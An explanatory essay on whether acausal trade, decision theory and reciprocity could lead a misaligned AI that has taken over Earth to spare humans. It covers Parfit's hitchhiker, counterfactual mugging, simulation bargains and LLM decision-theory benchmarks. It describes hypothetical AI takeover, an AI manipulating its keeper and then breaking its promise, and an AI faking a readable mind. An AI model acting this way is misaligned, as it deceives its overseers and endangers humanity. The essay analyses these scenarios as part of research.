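# Acausal trade and reciprocity as reasons for a misaligned AI to spare humanity

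## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals differ from what humans want. Many researchers fear that such a system could one day take control of Earth and would then kill everyone, either to remove a threat or to use the planet for something else. A number of writers, most of them on the web forum LessWrong, have argued that it might still leave humans alive. They think reality is big enough to contain other civilizations that built their AIs successfully, and that some of these would further the misaligned AI's goals in return for sparing humans in places they can never visit. Other writers put less weight on this exchange and more on reciprocity. They argue that any agent might have ended up weak rather than strong, so agents in general gain from a practice of mercy.

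In the simplest version of the argument, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible has taken over Earth. Suppose the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, so that history keeps splitting into parallel branches, and that in another branch the same humans built an AI that shares their values and now control a great many planets. Those humans offer to turn ten planets in their branch into paperclips if the paperclip AI leaves Earth and its people alone in its own. The ten-to-one ratio comes from Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, who sets up the exchange with simulated worlds but considers it basically the same as a trade between branches.

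If the AI accepts, it gives up the one extra planet's worth of paperclips it would get by refusing, and it gets ten planets' worth elsewhere. If it cares about paperclips wherever they are, and if the two branches count equally, its net gain is nine planets' worth.

Branches need not count equally, though. The weight that a branch or universe carries when one adds up outcomes across reality is its measure. Say that human success has a measure of 0.2 and the AI's victory 0.8. Then the ten planets are worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the AI and the sacrifice costs it 0.8, so it still accepts. If success has a measure of only 0.05, the payment is worth 0.5 against a cost of 0.95, and the humans would have to offer more than nineteen planets. The AI also has to ask whether sparing Earth makes any difference to the payment. If it raises the chance of payment by only 30 percentage points, the 2 in the first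 case shrinks to 0.6 and the AI does better to refuse. In general it accepts when

d × k × M(payer) > c × M(AI)

where k is the number of planets on offer, c is what sparing humanity costs in planets, the two Ms are the measures of the payer's branch and the AI's, and d is how much the AI's restraint raises the probability of payment. Much of the dispute is about how large these five quantities are.

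In this debate, a payer is any civilization or aligned AI that controls resources and would spend some of them on the survival of humans elsewhere. Whether a payer would give ten planets to save one depends on how it values resources. An agent has linear returns if it values each extra unit as much as the last, and diminishing returns if it values each extra unit less. A payer with linear returns that values Earth no more than any other planet gains nothing from this trade. If the payer's branch and the AI's branch have equal measure, meaning that they count equally, the payer will give up at most one planet for Earth, and the AI, which also has linear returns, will not accept less than one. Unequal measures don't help, because if the payer's branch counts for less, a planet given up there matters less to the payer and to the AI in the same proportion.

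Matolcsi agrees that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing. It benefits people who want their friends and their friends' children to live, and who hardly care whether their civilization ends up with a billion planets or ten fewer.

Gains can also arise when the two sides find different things easy to provide. LessWrong's reference entry *Acausal trade* gives a toy case in which one agent needs time for its goal and the other needs space. If the agent that needs time is where space is plentiful, and the other is where time is plentiful, both do better if each serves the other's goal. These gains don't depend on either agent having diminishing returns. It is harder to see what a paperclip maximizer and a human civilization could swap in this way, since both mostly want matter and energy.

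### Bargains without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other, where each acts on a prediction of what the other does. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* fairly describes it as a speculative form of cooperation. The idea grew out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

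Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a speculative essay published on Slate Star Codex on April Fools' Day, illustrates acausal trade with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each has a computer with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One sees that the other means to defect, so he plans to defect too, and the other can see him planning it. Both know they are heading for mutual defection, so each forms the intention to cooperate if the other will. Neither has to trust the other, because each can check in the simulation that the other has formed the same intention before cooperating.

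The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion without relying on simulations. In a game described in the LessWrong entry, twenty strangers can each ask for a billion dollars, which is paid only if exactly one of them asks. A player who expects the others to reason as she does should ask with a probability of one in twenty. The chance that exactly one player asks is then about 38 percent, so each player's expected winnings are about 19 million dollars. If everyone reasons that they lose nothing by asking, all twenty ask and nobody is paid.

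Acausal trade, as LessWrong defines it, doesn't require the partners to resemble each other, share any goals or have direct evidence that the other exists. An agent may have only an estimate of the probability that a suitable partner exists, and it does less for that partner when the probability is lower. Unlike in ordinary bargaining, nobody can enforce the deal, retaliate against a betrayal or tell others about it.

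These partners might live in other branches. They might also live in our own universe but too far away for light, and therefore any signal, ever to reach us. Or they might live in other universes if, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, every consistent mathematical structure exists as a universe of its own. In Alexander's retelling, the simpler universes exist "more", which is one way of giving them measure. Nearby branches look the most promising for human survival, since the people there share our history up to the split and have an obvious reason to care about us. The inhabitants of an arbitrary mathematical universe may have no interest in us.

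Some outcomes that seem possible happen in no branch. Quantum uncertainty is uncertainty about which branch one is in, when branches with each outcome exist. Someone who has measured a particle's spin but not yet read the dial is uncertain in this way. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that is the same in every branch. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of pi may give each possible digit a one in ten chance, but the digit is the same in every branch. The difficulty of aligning an AI may also be the same in every branch. If so, a 20 percent chance that humans succeed need not mean that they succeed in 20 percent of branches.

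Whether the paperclip AI should take the deal also depends on its decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best effects. One that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. One that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. One that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) acts on the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in.

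Suppose each of these agents plays a game against an exact copy of itself, in which each player can keep one dollar or give the other player three. The CDT agent keeps its dollar because its choice has no causal effect on the copy's. The copy reasons the same way, so each ends with one dollar. EDT and FDT agents give, so each ends with three. UDT agents also give, and differ from EDT and FDT agents only when new information arrives. A UDT agent that has learned it is on the winning side still acts on the policy it would have chosen beforehand.

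A CDT agent therefore treats the ten planets in the other branch as beyond its influence and sparing Earth as a loss of one planet. The exception is a CDT agent that suspects it is in a simulation run by those offering the planets, since the reward could then be an ordinary effect of its actions. Matolcsi also prefers to frame the argument in terms of simulations, but because he finds them simpler to think about and less confusing than acausal trade.

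### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument needs six things to hold.

1. The winner keeps to the bargain after learning that it won. By then the AI holds Earth, and nobody in another branch can take it back.
2. Each side's act depends on the other's. A payer who would pay whatever the AI did gives it no reason to spare anyone, and a payer who cannot predict what it did is no better. This is the d in the inequality above.
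3. Enough of reality contains willing payers. Somebody has to have succeeded where the humans on this Earth failed, in places with enough measure to matter, and has to want to spend planets on strangers.
4. The AI values the payment, and the payer can know what to pay. Ten planets in another branch are worth nothing to an AI that cares only about the paperclips around it. If it wants something odder than paperclips, the payer has to work out the goals of a machine that never existed in her own branch.
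5. The offer exceeds the cost. Earth is a tiny part of what the AI could eventually own, but it is also where the AI starts, so working around eight billion people may cost it more than one planet's worth of matter.
6. No rival bid wins, and what the payer buys is human survival. Other agents elsewhere may want Earth for something else and offer more. And an AI could keep its side of a loosely worded bargain by preserving humans in a form that few of them would choose.

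Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, and treats the premises as independent, gets about 26 percent for the whole argument. This calculation is too crude because the premises are related. A larger offer can make up for the fact that few parties would deliver on it, so premises 3 and 5 can partly substitute for each other. Anyone who doubts that an AI's choice can be tied to events in another branch will probably doubt both premises 1 and 2.

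### Trade, reciprocity and reputation

The premises describe a trade in which a particular party offers a particular AI something in return. The philosophical ideas behind it are older than the debate about AI takeover. In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher tries to show that choice and ethics survive in a wholly deterministic universe. Tom Clark's review, also titled *Good and Real* (2006), summarizes the main steps. Drescher defends the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, then turns to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put a fortune in a box if, and only if, it foresaw that you would turn down a smaller sum. Drescher holds that it makes sense to turn down the smaller sum for the sake of the fortune, even though doing so cannot cause the fortune to be there, because the two are connected by a non-causal link that he calls a subjunctive means-end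 relation. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same link gives self-interested players a reason to cooperate, and from there Drescher derives something like the golden rule. Clark admired the book but wrote that this step had not become intuitive to him on a first reading. Premise 2 depends on a link of the same kind.

The first application to a hostile AI that Matolcsi knows of is a message Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 mailing list in 2007, which combined a threat with an offer. Nelson imagined a rogue AI that appears in 2040, whose only goal is to compute some quantity C to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn Earth into computing hardware. He proposed making a loud public promise in advance that, if a friendly AI arrived instead, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue with the same beliefs and observations. He would switch the copy off before it finished computing C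 if it moved to destroy mankind, but let it finish if it rewrote itself to be friendly. The real rogue, having read the promise on the internet, could not be sure that it was not the copy. Nelson thought the plan had a low but nonzero chance of success.

His choice of goal made the argument easier, because a calculation finished in a simulation still counts as finished, whereas a paperclip maximizer might not count simulated paperclips as paperclips. Matolcsi avoids this problem by offering the AI planets in the real universe. He also drops most of the threat, since he thinks it wrong to attack what another agent values and grants that a smart AI might ignore threats anyway. In the years between the two proposals, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly discussed a related idea, which it called "anthropic capture".

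An AI can adopt reciprocity as a general policy without identifying a particular trading partner. Alexander presented this idea in a short story from about 2012, which he republished as Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017). A newborn AI works out that it is almost certainly not the oldest in the universe and that an older one will crush it. It simulates this older brother to negotiate its surrender, and finds that he is frightened too, because he can't know that he is the oldest. He asks it to picture two stars a thousand light years apart, each of which may already have produced an AI. Each AI faces an even chance of annihilation. If both adopt the policy that the stronger protects the weaker one's values wherever this is not too inconvenient, each gains near-certain survival and gives up little. The older brother also demands that the strong spare any biological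 species that would one day have built an AI, and he promises to destroy any AI that has not committed to this.

Readers found weak points within days. One commenter, Loquat, observed that an AI considering the bargain already exists, so AIs that were never built can't hurt it. It could make peace with every AI it meets and still wipe out species that haven't built one yet, much as established firms collude against newcomers. Another, aphyer, pointed out that the bargain assumes diminishing returns. An AI with linear returns would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of the whole universe to a certain half. If an AI's satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, and the whole universe is worth 1, the certain half is worth 0.71 and the gamble only 0.50. So mutual protection among AIs appeals mainly to those with diminishing returns, while the ten-planet offer can tempt even an AI with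 linear returns, because the side making the offer gives more than it receives.

The story's terms also wouldn't protect the humans in the paperclip case. They cover only species that have yet to build an AI, and these humans have built one and lost to it. A policy that protects them has to be wider, something like "the strong spare the weak". Alexander moves in that direction in his 2018 essay. He suggests that AIs pooling their values across universes could weight members by strength alone, but might decide to give the weaker ones more weight, since each would want that if it had turned out weak. He also describes a bargain very close to the paperclip case. One superintelligence leaves a small civilization alone, and in exchange another makes paperclips out of an uninhabited star in its own universe.

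Civilizations can combine the two approaches through acausal insurance. Before they know their fate, they share a policy that those that succeed will give up resources to save those that fail. The civilizations reciprocate with one another, and the successful ones compensate the AIs that hold the failed ones captive through ordinary acausal trade.

Unlike acausal trade, reputation works by ordinary cause and effect. An AI that spreads beyond Earth may one day meet aliens, who may treat it according to how it treated the species that built it. This argument requires no unusual decision theory and no other branches, but it does require aliens within reach who can learn what happened on Earth and who care about it. An AI that follows CDT and cares only about its own branch could therefore reject premises 1 and 2 and still keep humans alive because it might meet such aliens. Alexander's story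 falls between reputation and acausal trade, since the two brothers expect to meet in a million years but settle their terms before either has seen the other.

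## Why a victorious AI would pay once it knows it has won

Before taking over Earth, an AI may have welcomed a rule that winners spare losers, since it could not be sure of winning. Once it knows it has won, the rule no longer benefits it. In the paperclip example, following the rule means giving up a planet's worth of matter, and nobody in the AI's branch can punish it for breaking the rule. Premise 1 requires the AI to follow the rule anyway.

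Decision theorists have studied the same problem in thought experiments where someone is asked to pay after learning that paying can no longer benefit them.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man stranded in the desert who will die unless a passing driver helps him. The driver cares only about money and is very good at reading people. She will take him to the city only if she expects him to withdraw $10,000 there and give it to her. He promises to pay and she believes him, but once they reach the city, he could walk away without paying.

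Suppose he values his life at $1 million and the driver reads people correctly 95 percent of the time. She rescues 95 percent of those who would pay, so they average 0.95 × $990,000 = $940,500. She rescues only 5 percent of those who wouldn't, so they average $50,000. Payers come out ahead whenever she is right more than about 50.3 percent of the time.

At the cash machine, a CDT agent keeps the money, because paying would cause nothing except a loss of $10,000. An EDT agent also keeps it. In the desert, evidence that he would pay would have been good news about his survival, but now he already knows that he survived. An FDT agent pays, because the driver predicted his choice by working out how he makes decisions, and she would have left him in the desert if that way of deciding led him to keep the money. A UDT agent pays because he follows the policy that was best before he knew whether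 she would stop.

The AI's situation is less like the hitchhiker's than it seems. He reached the city only because he is the sort of person who pays, but the paperclip AI controls Earth whether or not it is the sort of AI that spares people. His reason for paying would apply to the AI if, for example, its makers had switched it on only because they foresaw that it would be merciful, but in the usual story they made no such prediction.

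### Counterfactual mugging

The puzzle of counterfactual mugging is a closer match. A perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega explains all this and tells you that the coin landed tails.

Before the toss, someone disposed to pay can expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and someone disposed to refuse can expect nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $100. The paperclip AI is in the same position, with its victory in place of tails, one planet in place of the $100, and ten planets in place of the $10,000. In advance, a policy of sparing humans is worth 4.5 planets to the AI if the two branches have equal measure, and 1.2 planets with the measures of 0.2 and 0.8 used earlier. Once the AI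 has won, following the policy means giving up a planet in the only branch it will ever see.

The agents' choices depend on the kind of coin. Suppose it is a quantum coin and the many-worlds reading is right. Then there is a branch where the coin landed heads, and somebody there receives $10,000 if Omega predicted that you would pay. If you care only about money in your own branch, you refuse under both CDT and EDT. If you count money in both branches equally, a CDT agent still refuses, because its choice can't cause anything to happen in the other branch. An EDT agent pays, because paying is strong evidence that Omega has paid out in the other branch.

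Suppose that Omega uses the parity of the millionth digit of pi instead. To someone who hasn't calculated it, odd and even look equally likely, and the expected gain from being a payer is again $4,950. You then calculate the digit and find that its parity counts as tails, and Omega asks for its $100. There is no branch where the digit came out differently, so nobody gets the $10,000, and even an EDT agent who cares about every branch refuses to pay.

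A UDT agent still pays if it evaluates policies from a starting point where the digit was unknown, but it refuses if that starting point already included the digits of pi. UDT doesn't specify how much mathematics the agent should pretend not to know. FDT has a similar gap, and *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) points out that it also comes in several versions. The usual version evaluates the agent's decision procedure from before the observation, so it behaves like UDT in these cases. A version that took the observation into account first would refuse wherever the agent cared only about its own branch.

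| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT (usual version) | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker at the cash machine | keeps the money | keeps the money | pays | pays |
| Quantum coin, agent cares only about its own branch | refuses | refuses | pays | pays |
| Quantum coin, agent cares about both branches | refuses | pays | pays | pays |
| Digit of pi, already calculated | refuses | refuses | depends on the starting point | depends on the starting point |

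The third row matters most for human survival. If quantum events decided whether alignment succeeded, and the AI wants paperclips in every branch, it can know that it won and still expect more paperclips overall if it spares Earth. It doesn't have to reason as it would have before it knew the outcome. Premise 1 then requires little more than rejecting CDT, and the argument rests mainly on premise 2, which requires the payer's act to depend on the AI's.

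If the difficulty of alignment is instead the same in every branch, the AI may be like someone who has already calculated the digit. Humans who solved alignment might not exist anywhere, and the AI would be keeping a bargain with people who seemed possible only because it didn't yet know how hard the problem was. A very capable AI might also have worked out the difficulty early on, which would leave it little earlier uncertainty to reason from.

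### Whether the AI needs a commitment

Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that the hitchhiker pays because he sees, at the cash machine, that he would have died in the desert if his way of deciding led to keeping the money. If the driver predicts accurately, the hitchhiker can't both reach the city and keep the money. Soares rejects the common description of an agent who pays Omega as one that keeps an earlier commitment. In his view, the hitchhiker's reason for paying is not that he promised to or once resolved to.

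A victorious AI that reasoned like this would compare the total consequences, across all branches, of sparing Earth and of taking it. It would not single out any branch as the real one, and it would give the branch where it won the same weight before and after learning it was there. Learning that it had won would therefore not change its decision. Soares is nonetheless pessimistic about the bargain. In comments quoted in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he objects that successful humans may be too rare and may have better uses for their planets.

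His opponents reply that the agent can look around and see which branch it is in, just as the hitchhiker can see that he has reached the city. An agent that knows which world is actual and cares only about that world has no obvious reason to act on the opinion it held when it knew less.

The philosopher William MacAskill presses this objection with a case involving two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would choose the right one, and she left a note saying so. An agent following functional decision theory takes the left box and burns, because agents who choose left almost never find a bomb there and save $100. MacAskill objects that you can already see the bomb and know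 that taking the left box will kill you.

The essay distinguishes dispositions that are useful to have from acts that are rational to perform. It grants that, in the bomb case, a disposition to choose left is a good one to have been born with, but denies that this gives you any reason to choose left and burn. Similarly, a merciful nature might have been useful to the AI, even though it does better to take Earth once it has won. This follows if the AI cares only about its own branch. If it also wants paperclips elsewhere and the payers are real, sparing Earth gets it something it wants, so the bomb case is no longer analogous.

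Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, has said that he no longer fully endorses it. His doubts mean that UDT isn't a settled account of how an ideal reasoner behaves, so we can't assume that a superintelligence will follow it, though they don't vindicate CDT.

Academic philosophers have approached the question through binding, the ability to fix one's future acts irrevocably. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces, first a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and offering them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth its size to her, and she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the others, each piece is worth taking, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself in advance to stop after 100 pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and no penalty. The three philosophers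 concluded that Eve's trouble is her inability to bind herself, not a fault in standard decision theory.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. A situation in which Eve can bind herself is a different situation, he argues, and it is no help to say that she would have been fine in some other one. He describes a rule on which she does well without binding, which he calls cohesive decision theory. She should perform the act picked out by the strategy *S* with the highest value of

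CoEU(*S*) = Σ ic(*w* : *S*) × iu(*w*)

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, ic(*w* : *S*) is her initial degree of belief in *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*, and iu(*w*) is how much she initially valued that world. In effect she does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start. The rule demands no willpower and no earlier promise, so an AI that followed it could spare humans without ever having thought about the matter before its victory.

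The natural objection is that a reasonable agent acts on what she believes now. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" simply means maximizing expected utility by one's current beliefs. He would judge the rule by whether it gives the right answers across many cases, and he admits that some of its answers are odd. Under the rule, an alcoholic should go to the bar even if she is sure she will drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Meacham concludes only that standard theory has defects, and leaves open that some form of it may still be best.

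Meacham's discussion also raises the question of what counts as an AI's initial beliefs. If they are the first beliefs it had, they came from training and may already have included a lot about its situation. Meacham notes that even an EDT agent who can bind herself will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if her initial beliefs already include what is in them. He prefers to use the beliefs an agent ought to have with no evidence. An AI reasoning from those beliefs wouldn't know who will win on Earth, but it takes a further argument to show why it should be guided by beliefs it never had.

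### Paying before the result is known

Matolcsi's proposal avoids much of this dispute by requiring the AI to commit early. The AI gets its ten planets only if it rewrites its own code so that it will never harm the humans, and does so before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. It fails if it starts investigating first. It may later become nearly certain that its world is real, but the safeguard will already be in place.

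An AI that takes this route gives up a planet before it knows whether it is in a simulation, so even a CDT agent can accept. If it complies, it gains ten planets with probability *p*, the chance that it is in such a simulation, and loses one planet with probability 1 − *p*. Complying is better when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. In another passage Matolcsi quotes, Soares thinks the share of copies in simulations is probably quite small compared with the share in raw physics. If the AI puts *p* at 1 percent, the simulators have to offer more than 99 planets.

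An EDT agent has its own reason to act before it learns which branch it is in. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will tell you what is in the opaque box unless you pay them $1. An EDT agent pays, because it knows that once it is told, it will take both boxes whatever the opaque one holds, and a reliable predictor will have foreseen this and left that box empty. For the same reason, an EDT agent about to take over the world might prefer to commit itself to sparing humanity, or to put off finding out which branch it is in.

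A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will soon stop being one. It expects to meet people like Parfit's driver, who would leave it stranded as it is. So it turns itself into an agent that pays any driver who reads its character after the change, since in those cases the change causes the rescue. People in this debate call the result son-of-CDT.

A CDT agent that modifies itself changes how it responds only to predictions that the modification can causally affect. Meacham similarly points out that a CDT agent who can bind herself still takes both boxes if the predictor made its prediction before she was born. Humans who succeeded in another branch split from the AI's branch before it took over, and probably before anyone built it, so the AI can't affect them by changing its own code. An AI following son-of-CDT would therefore keep agreements with anyone who later inspects it, but would still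 give nothing to those in other branches who keep their side of a trade.

### Whether a real AI would reason this way

All of this assumes an AI that takes such arguments seriously, and it may ignore them. An agent that acts on offers it can't observe can be manipulated by whoever invents the distant payer with the largest offer. Ignoring all such arguments is easy and guards against this. Whether it is a good policy depends on whether the payers exist. If they do, and the branches have equal measure, an AI that ignores them loses nine planets net.

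An AI might also be unsure which decision theory is correct. Suppose it gives probability *q* to theories on which the ten planets count, and the rest to CDT. One simple way to decide is to compare 10*q* planets with the one it gives up, which means sparing Earth if *q* is above 10 percent. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of reducing suffering, made a similar point about Newcomb's problem. With the usual prizes of $1 million and $1,000, uncertainty about decision theory by itself favours taking one box. He suggested replacing the million with $1,001 to see who would switch to taking both.

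*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal experiment from early 2026, gave Newcomb's problem to seven language models: Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and three Chinese models, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. All seven took one box when the prize was $1 million. When it was $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two, Gemini became much less confident, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that, with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, one box is worth about $991 and two about $1,010, but Grok still took one.

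The experiment also used the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. A simple EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the gene, while CDT and FDT agents smoke. Every model that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi did so with low confidence. FDT predicts this combination of one-boxing and smoking. The author asked the models the questions only a few times, partly from accounts with saved preferences, and warned that the wording may have influenced the answers.

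In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues made this testing more rigorous with a dataset now called DTBench. Some of its questions test whether a model can reason correctly about Newcomb-like situations, and others ask which decision theory it favours. They found that models that did better on the reasoning questions and on general measures of ability were more inclined to take one box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the share of matching answers to Newcomb-like questions as one measure of how similar two AI agents are. Two agents answering at random would match about 34 percent of the time. One sample question asks whether someone about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should put on a sleep mask first, which tests whether a model recognises that not knowing what is in the boxes can be useful.

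Later models lean the same way when asked directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100. Emery Cooper reviewed 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. On 13 of them, EDT, its updateless variant and FDT all agree, so the model was departing from all three. On only two does ordinary EDT disagree with its updateless variant and FDT, which is the disagreement that matters for premise 1 when an agent cares only about its own branch.

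Cooper set aside another 16 answers because the questions mixed decision theory with other matters. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of that model's published documentation, describes one such question. A user's machine-learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. The model said no all four times. The benchmark counts that as a CDT answer, although it may only reflect a view about what an assistant owes its users.

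Training can change these attitudes. In the Kimi experiment, researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on games against a copy of itself. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The researchers scored each attempt by how it would do against the other attempts in its group of 16, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. An attempt that defects always does at least as well as the average, so the model learned to defect, and its average score fell.

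The effect spread to abstract questions. After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to say CDT was the correct theory. On 130 DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with one's twin, the model said yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

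A commenter on the experiment showed why ordinary reinforcement learning should also teach two-boxing. Let *p* be the model's probability of taking one box, let *x* be 1 if it takes one box on a given attempt and 0 if it takes two, and let the reward be 10*p* − *x*. All attempts in a group share the same *p* because they come from the same model, so those that take two boxes always score one point more than those that take one. Training therefore lowers *p*, even though the average reward, 9*p*, also falls.

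The researchers say they showed only that such an effect is possible in a simplified setting, and that they can't estimate its size in commercial training. Other commenters expected companies to reward groups of agents for joint results, which would favour cooperation. One reply was that commercial incentives would still produce only son-of-CDT. Such an AI would cooperate smoothly with its own copies but have no reason to spare humans for the sake of payers in another branch.

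No model in these tests had to give up anything for its answer. The tests measured models' stated views on decision theory and, to some extent, how they play for points. Premise 1 is about an AI that would have to give up a planet's worth of what it wants most.

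## How parties that never meet can make their acts depend on each other

An AI willing to keep a bargain after winning still needs someone to bargain with. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) argues that a paperclip maximizer that follows FDT or UDT cooperates only when cooperating gets it more paperclips, which requires the other side's cooperation to depend on its own. Soares wrote it to correct the belief that agents who follow these theories are friendly to one another by nature. People had suggested to him that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds.

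He illustrates this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A being called Omicron puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever the player is going to do, and lets the player take either or both. An FDT agent takes both. In the ordinary version, where the $1 million depends on a prediction of the player's choice, it takes only the $1 million box, provided the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

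The paperclip case has the same structure. Suppose successful humans in another branch of equal measure can pay ten planets or nothing, and that Earth's survival in the AI's branch is worth thirty planets to them. Counting gains and losses in planets, the outcomes are:

| | Humans pay ten planets | Humans pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI spares Earth | AI 10, humans 20 | AI 0, humans 30 |
| AI takes Earth | AI 11, humans −10 | AI 1, humans 0 |

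The AI gets one more planet by taking Earth whether or not the humans pay, and the humans save ten planets by not paying whatever the AI does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the two choices are independent, the AI takes Earth, the humans don't pay, and their payoffs are 1 and 0. If the choices always match, the AI gets 10 planets by sparing Earth and 1 by taking it, so it spares Earth. Partial dependence can also be enough, because sparing Earth is worthwhile if it raises the chance of payment by more than 10 percentage points. If the humans pay only when they predict that the AI will spare Earth, their predictions need to be correct more than 55 percent of the time.

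Soares compares people who would cooperate regardless to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An FDT agent defects against the rock. But it would cooperate with rocks in a world where they made up 10 percent of the players and the rest cooperated only with agents that were kind to rocks. With the AI's payoffs from the table, cooperating with everyone would earn it 10 on average, while defecting against the rocks would earn 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Soares doubts that the universe contains many players who reward kindness to rocks, and adds that the AI would weight them by how many paperclips they could offer.

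### Humans who cannot read the AI

Soares imagines a person who keeps an AI in a locked box and offers to release it in return for half the universe. He thinks a real AI would manipulate its keeper, but sets this aside. The keeper studies the AI without fully understanding it and gives it a 50 percent chance of keeping its word. An expected quarter of the universe seems better to her than what the next laboratory's AI would leave her, so she lets it out. Much later, the AI has to decide whether to give her half the universe. It can see that she was guessing and would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to her. Because its decision makes no difference to whether she released it, it keeps everything.

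To trade with this AI, she would have to see how its distant future self would decide. An AI that would keep its word has a reason to make its mind readable, but any AI has a stronger reason to make its mind only look readable. It could include a component that she would miss but an alien superintelligence would notice, and keep its promises only to partners who can find that component. Soares expects that anyone who understood minds well enough to rule this out could build an aligned AI instead.

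Humans inspecting many AIs would probably approve more of the aligned ones than the treacherous ones. But Soares says what matters is whether a particular AI's release depended on what it would later do. He thinks the AI could be so confident it didn't that it would refuse to give humanity even a single star. To refuse, it would have to put the chance that its release depended on its later acts below the chance of 75 fair coins all landing heads, about 1 in 38 billion trillion. He thinks a superintelligence could become that confident by studying its keeper's mistakes.

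A commenter replied that Soares had refuted the claim that humans would get half the universe, but not the claim that an AI would devote between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources to them. This objection is strongest if a third party compensates the AI. The AI owes nothing to people who couldn't predict it, but someone elsewhere who could predict it might still give it something in return for sparing them.

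Two parties that never meet could have linked choices because they reason alike, because each can predict the other, or because one can simulate the other.

### Similar reasoners

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) extended Hofstadter's argument about players who reason alike to civilizations across a very large universe. He argues that if we take the values of distant agents into account, it becomes more likely that they take ours into account. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Nobody has to model a particular partner or check afterwards whether it cooperated.

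The link is strongest between exact copies. *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, gives the example of a near-copy who differs from you only in shoe colour and would almost certainly choose as you do, and notes that the link weakens as the differences become more important. In its numerical example, a million agents can each put $1 toward their own values or $3 evenly toward everyone's, and 10,000 of them share your values. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

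If you take the dollar, your values gain about $21, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who do the same. If you share, your values gain about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. Halving your influence over both groups hardly changes the comparison, because it depends on the ratio between the two influences. In this example, sharing is worthwhile only if your influence over agents with other values is at least about a third of your influence over like-minded agents.

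Agents can cooperate even when no two of them can help each other. Nguyen and her co-authors describe three agents in a ring, each of whom can help only the next. If each sees its choice as keeping or giving, all three can face the same decision even though their physical actions differ. Similarly, an AI deciding whether to spare Earth and a civilization deciding whether to make paperclips might both be deciding whether to serve the values of others who cooperate.

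It is unclear how closely a victorious paperclip AI's decision would follow a human civilization's. Nguyen and colleagues call the ratio of influences highly contested and take no joint position on it, though Nguyen thinks it is high enough for cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL includes a piece titled *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* and says the subject is not currently a research priority for the centre. If the correlation is strong, ECL gives the AI a reason to serve the values of agents who cooperate, but the humans it has defeated benefit only if some of those agents want them alive.

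### Mutual prediction

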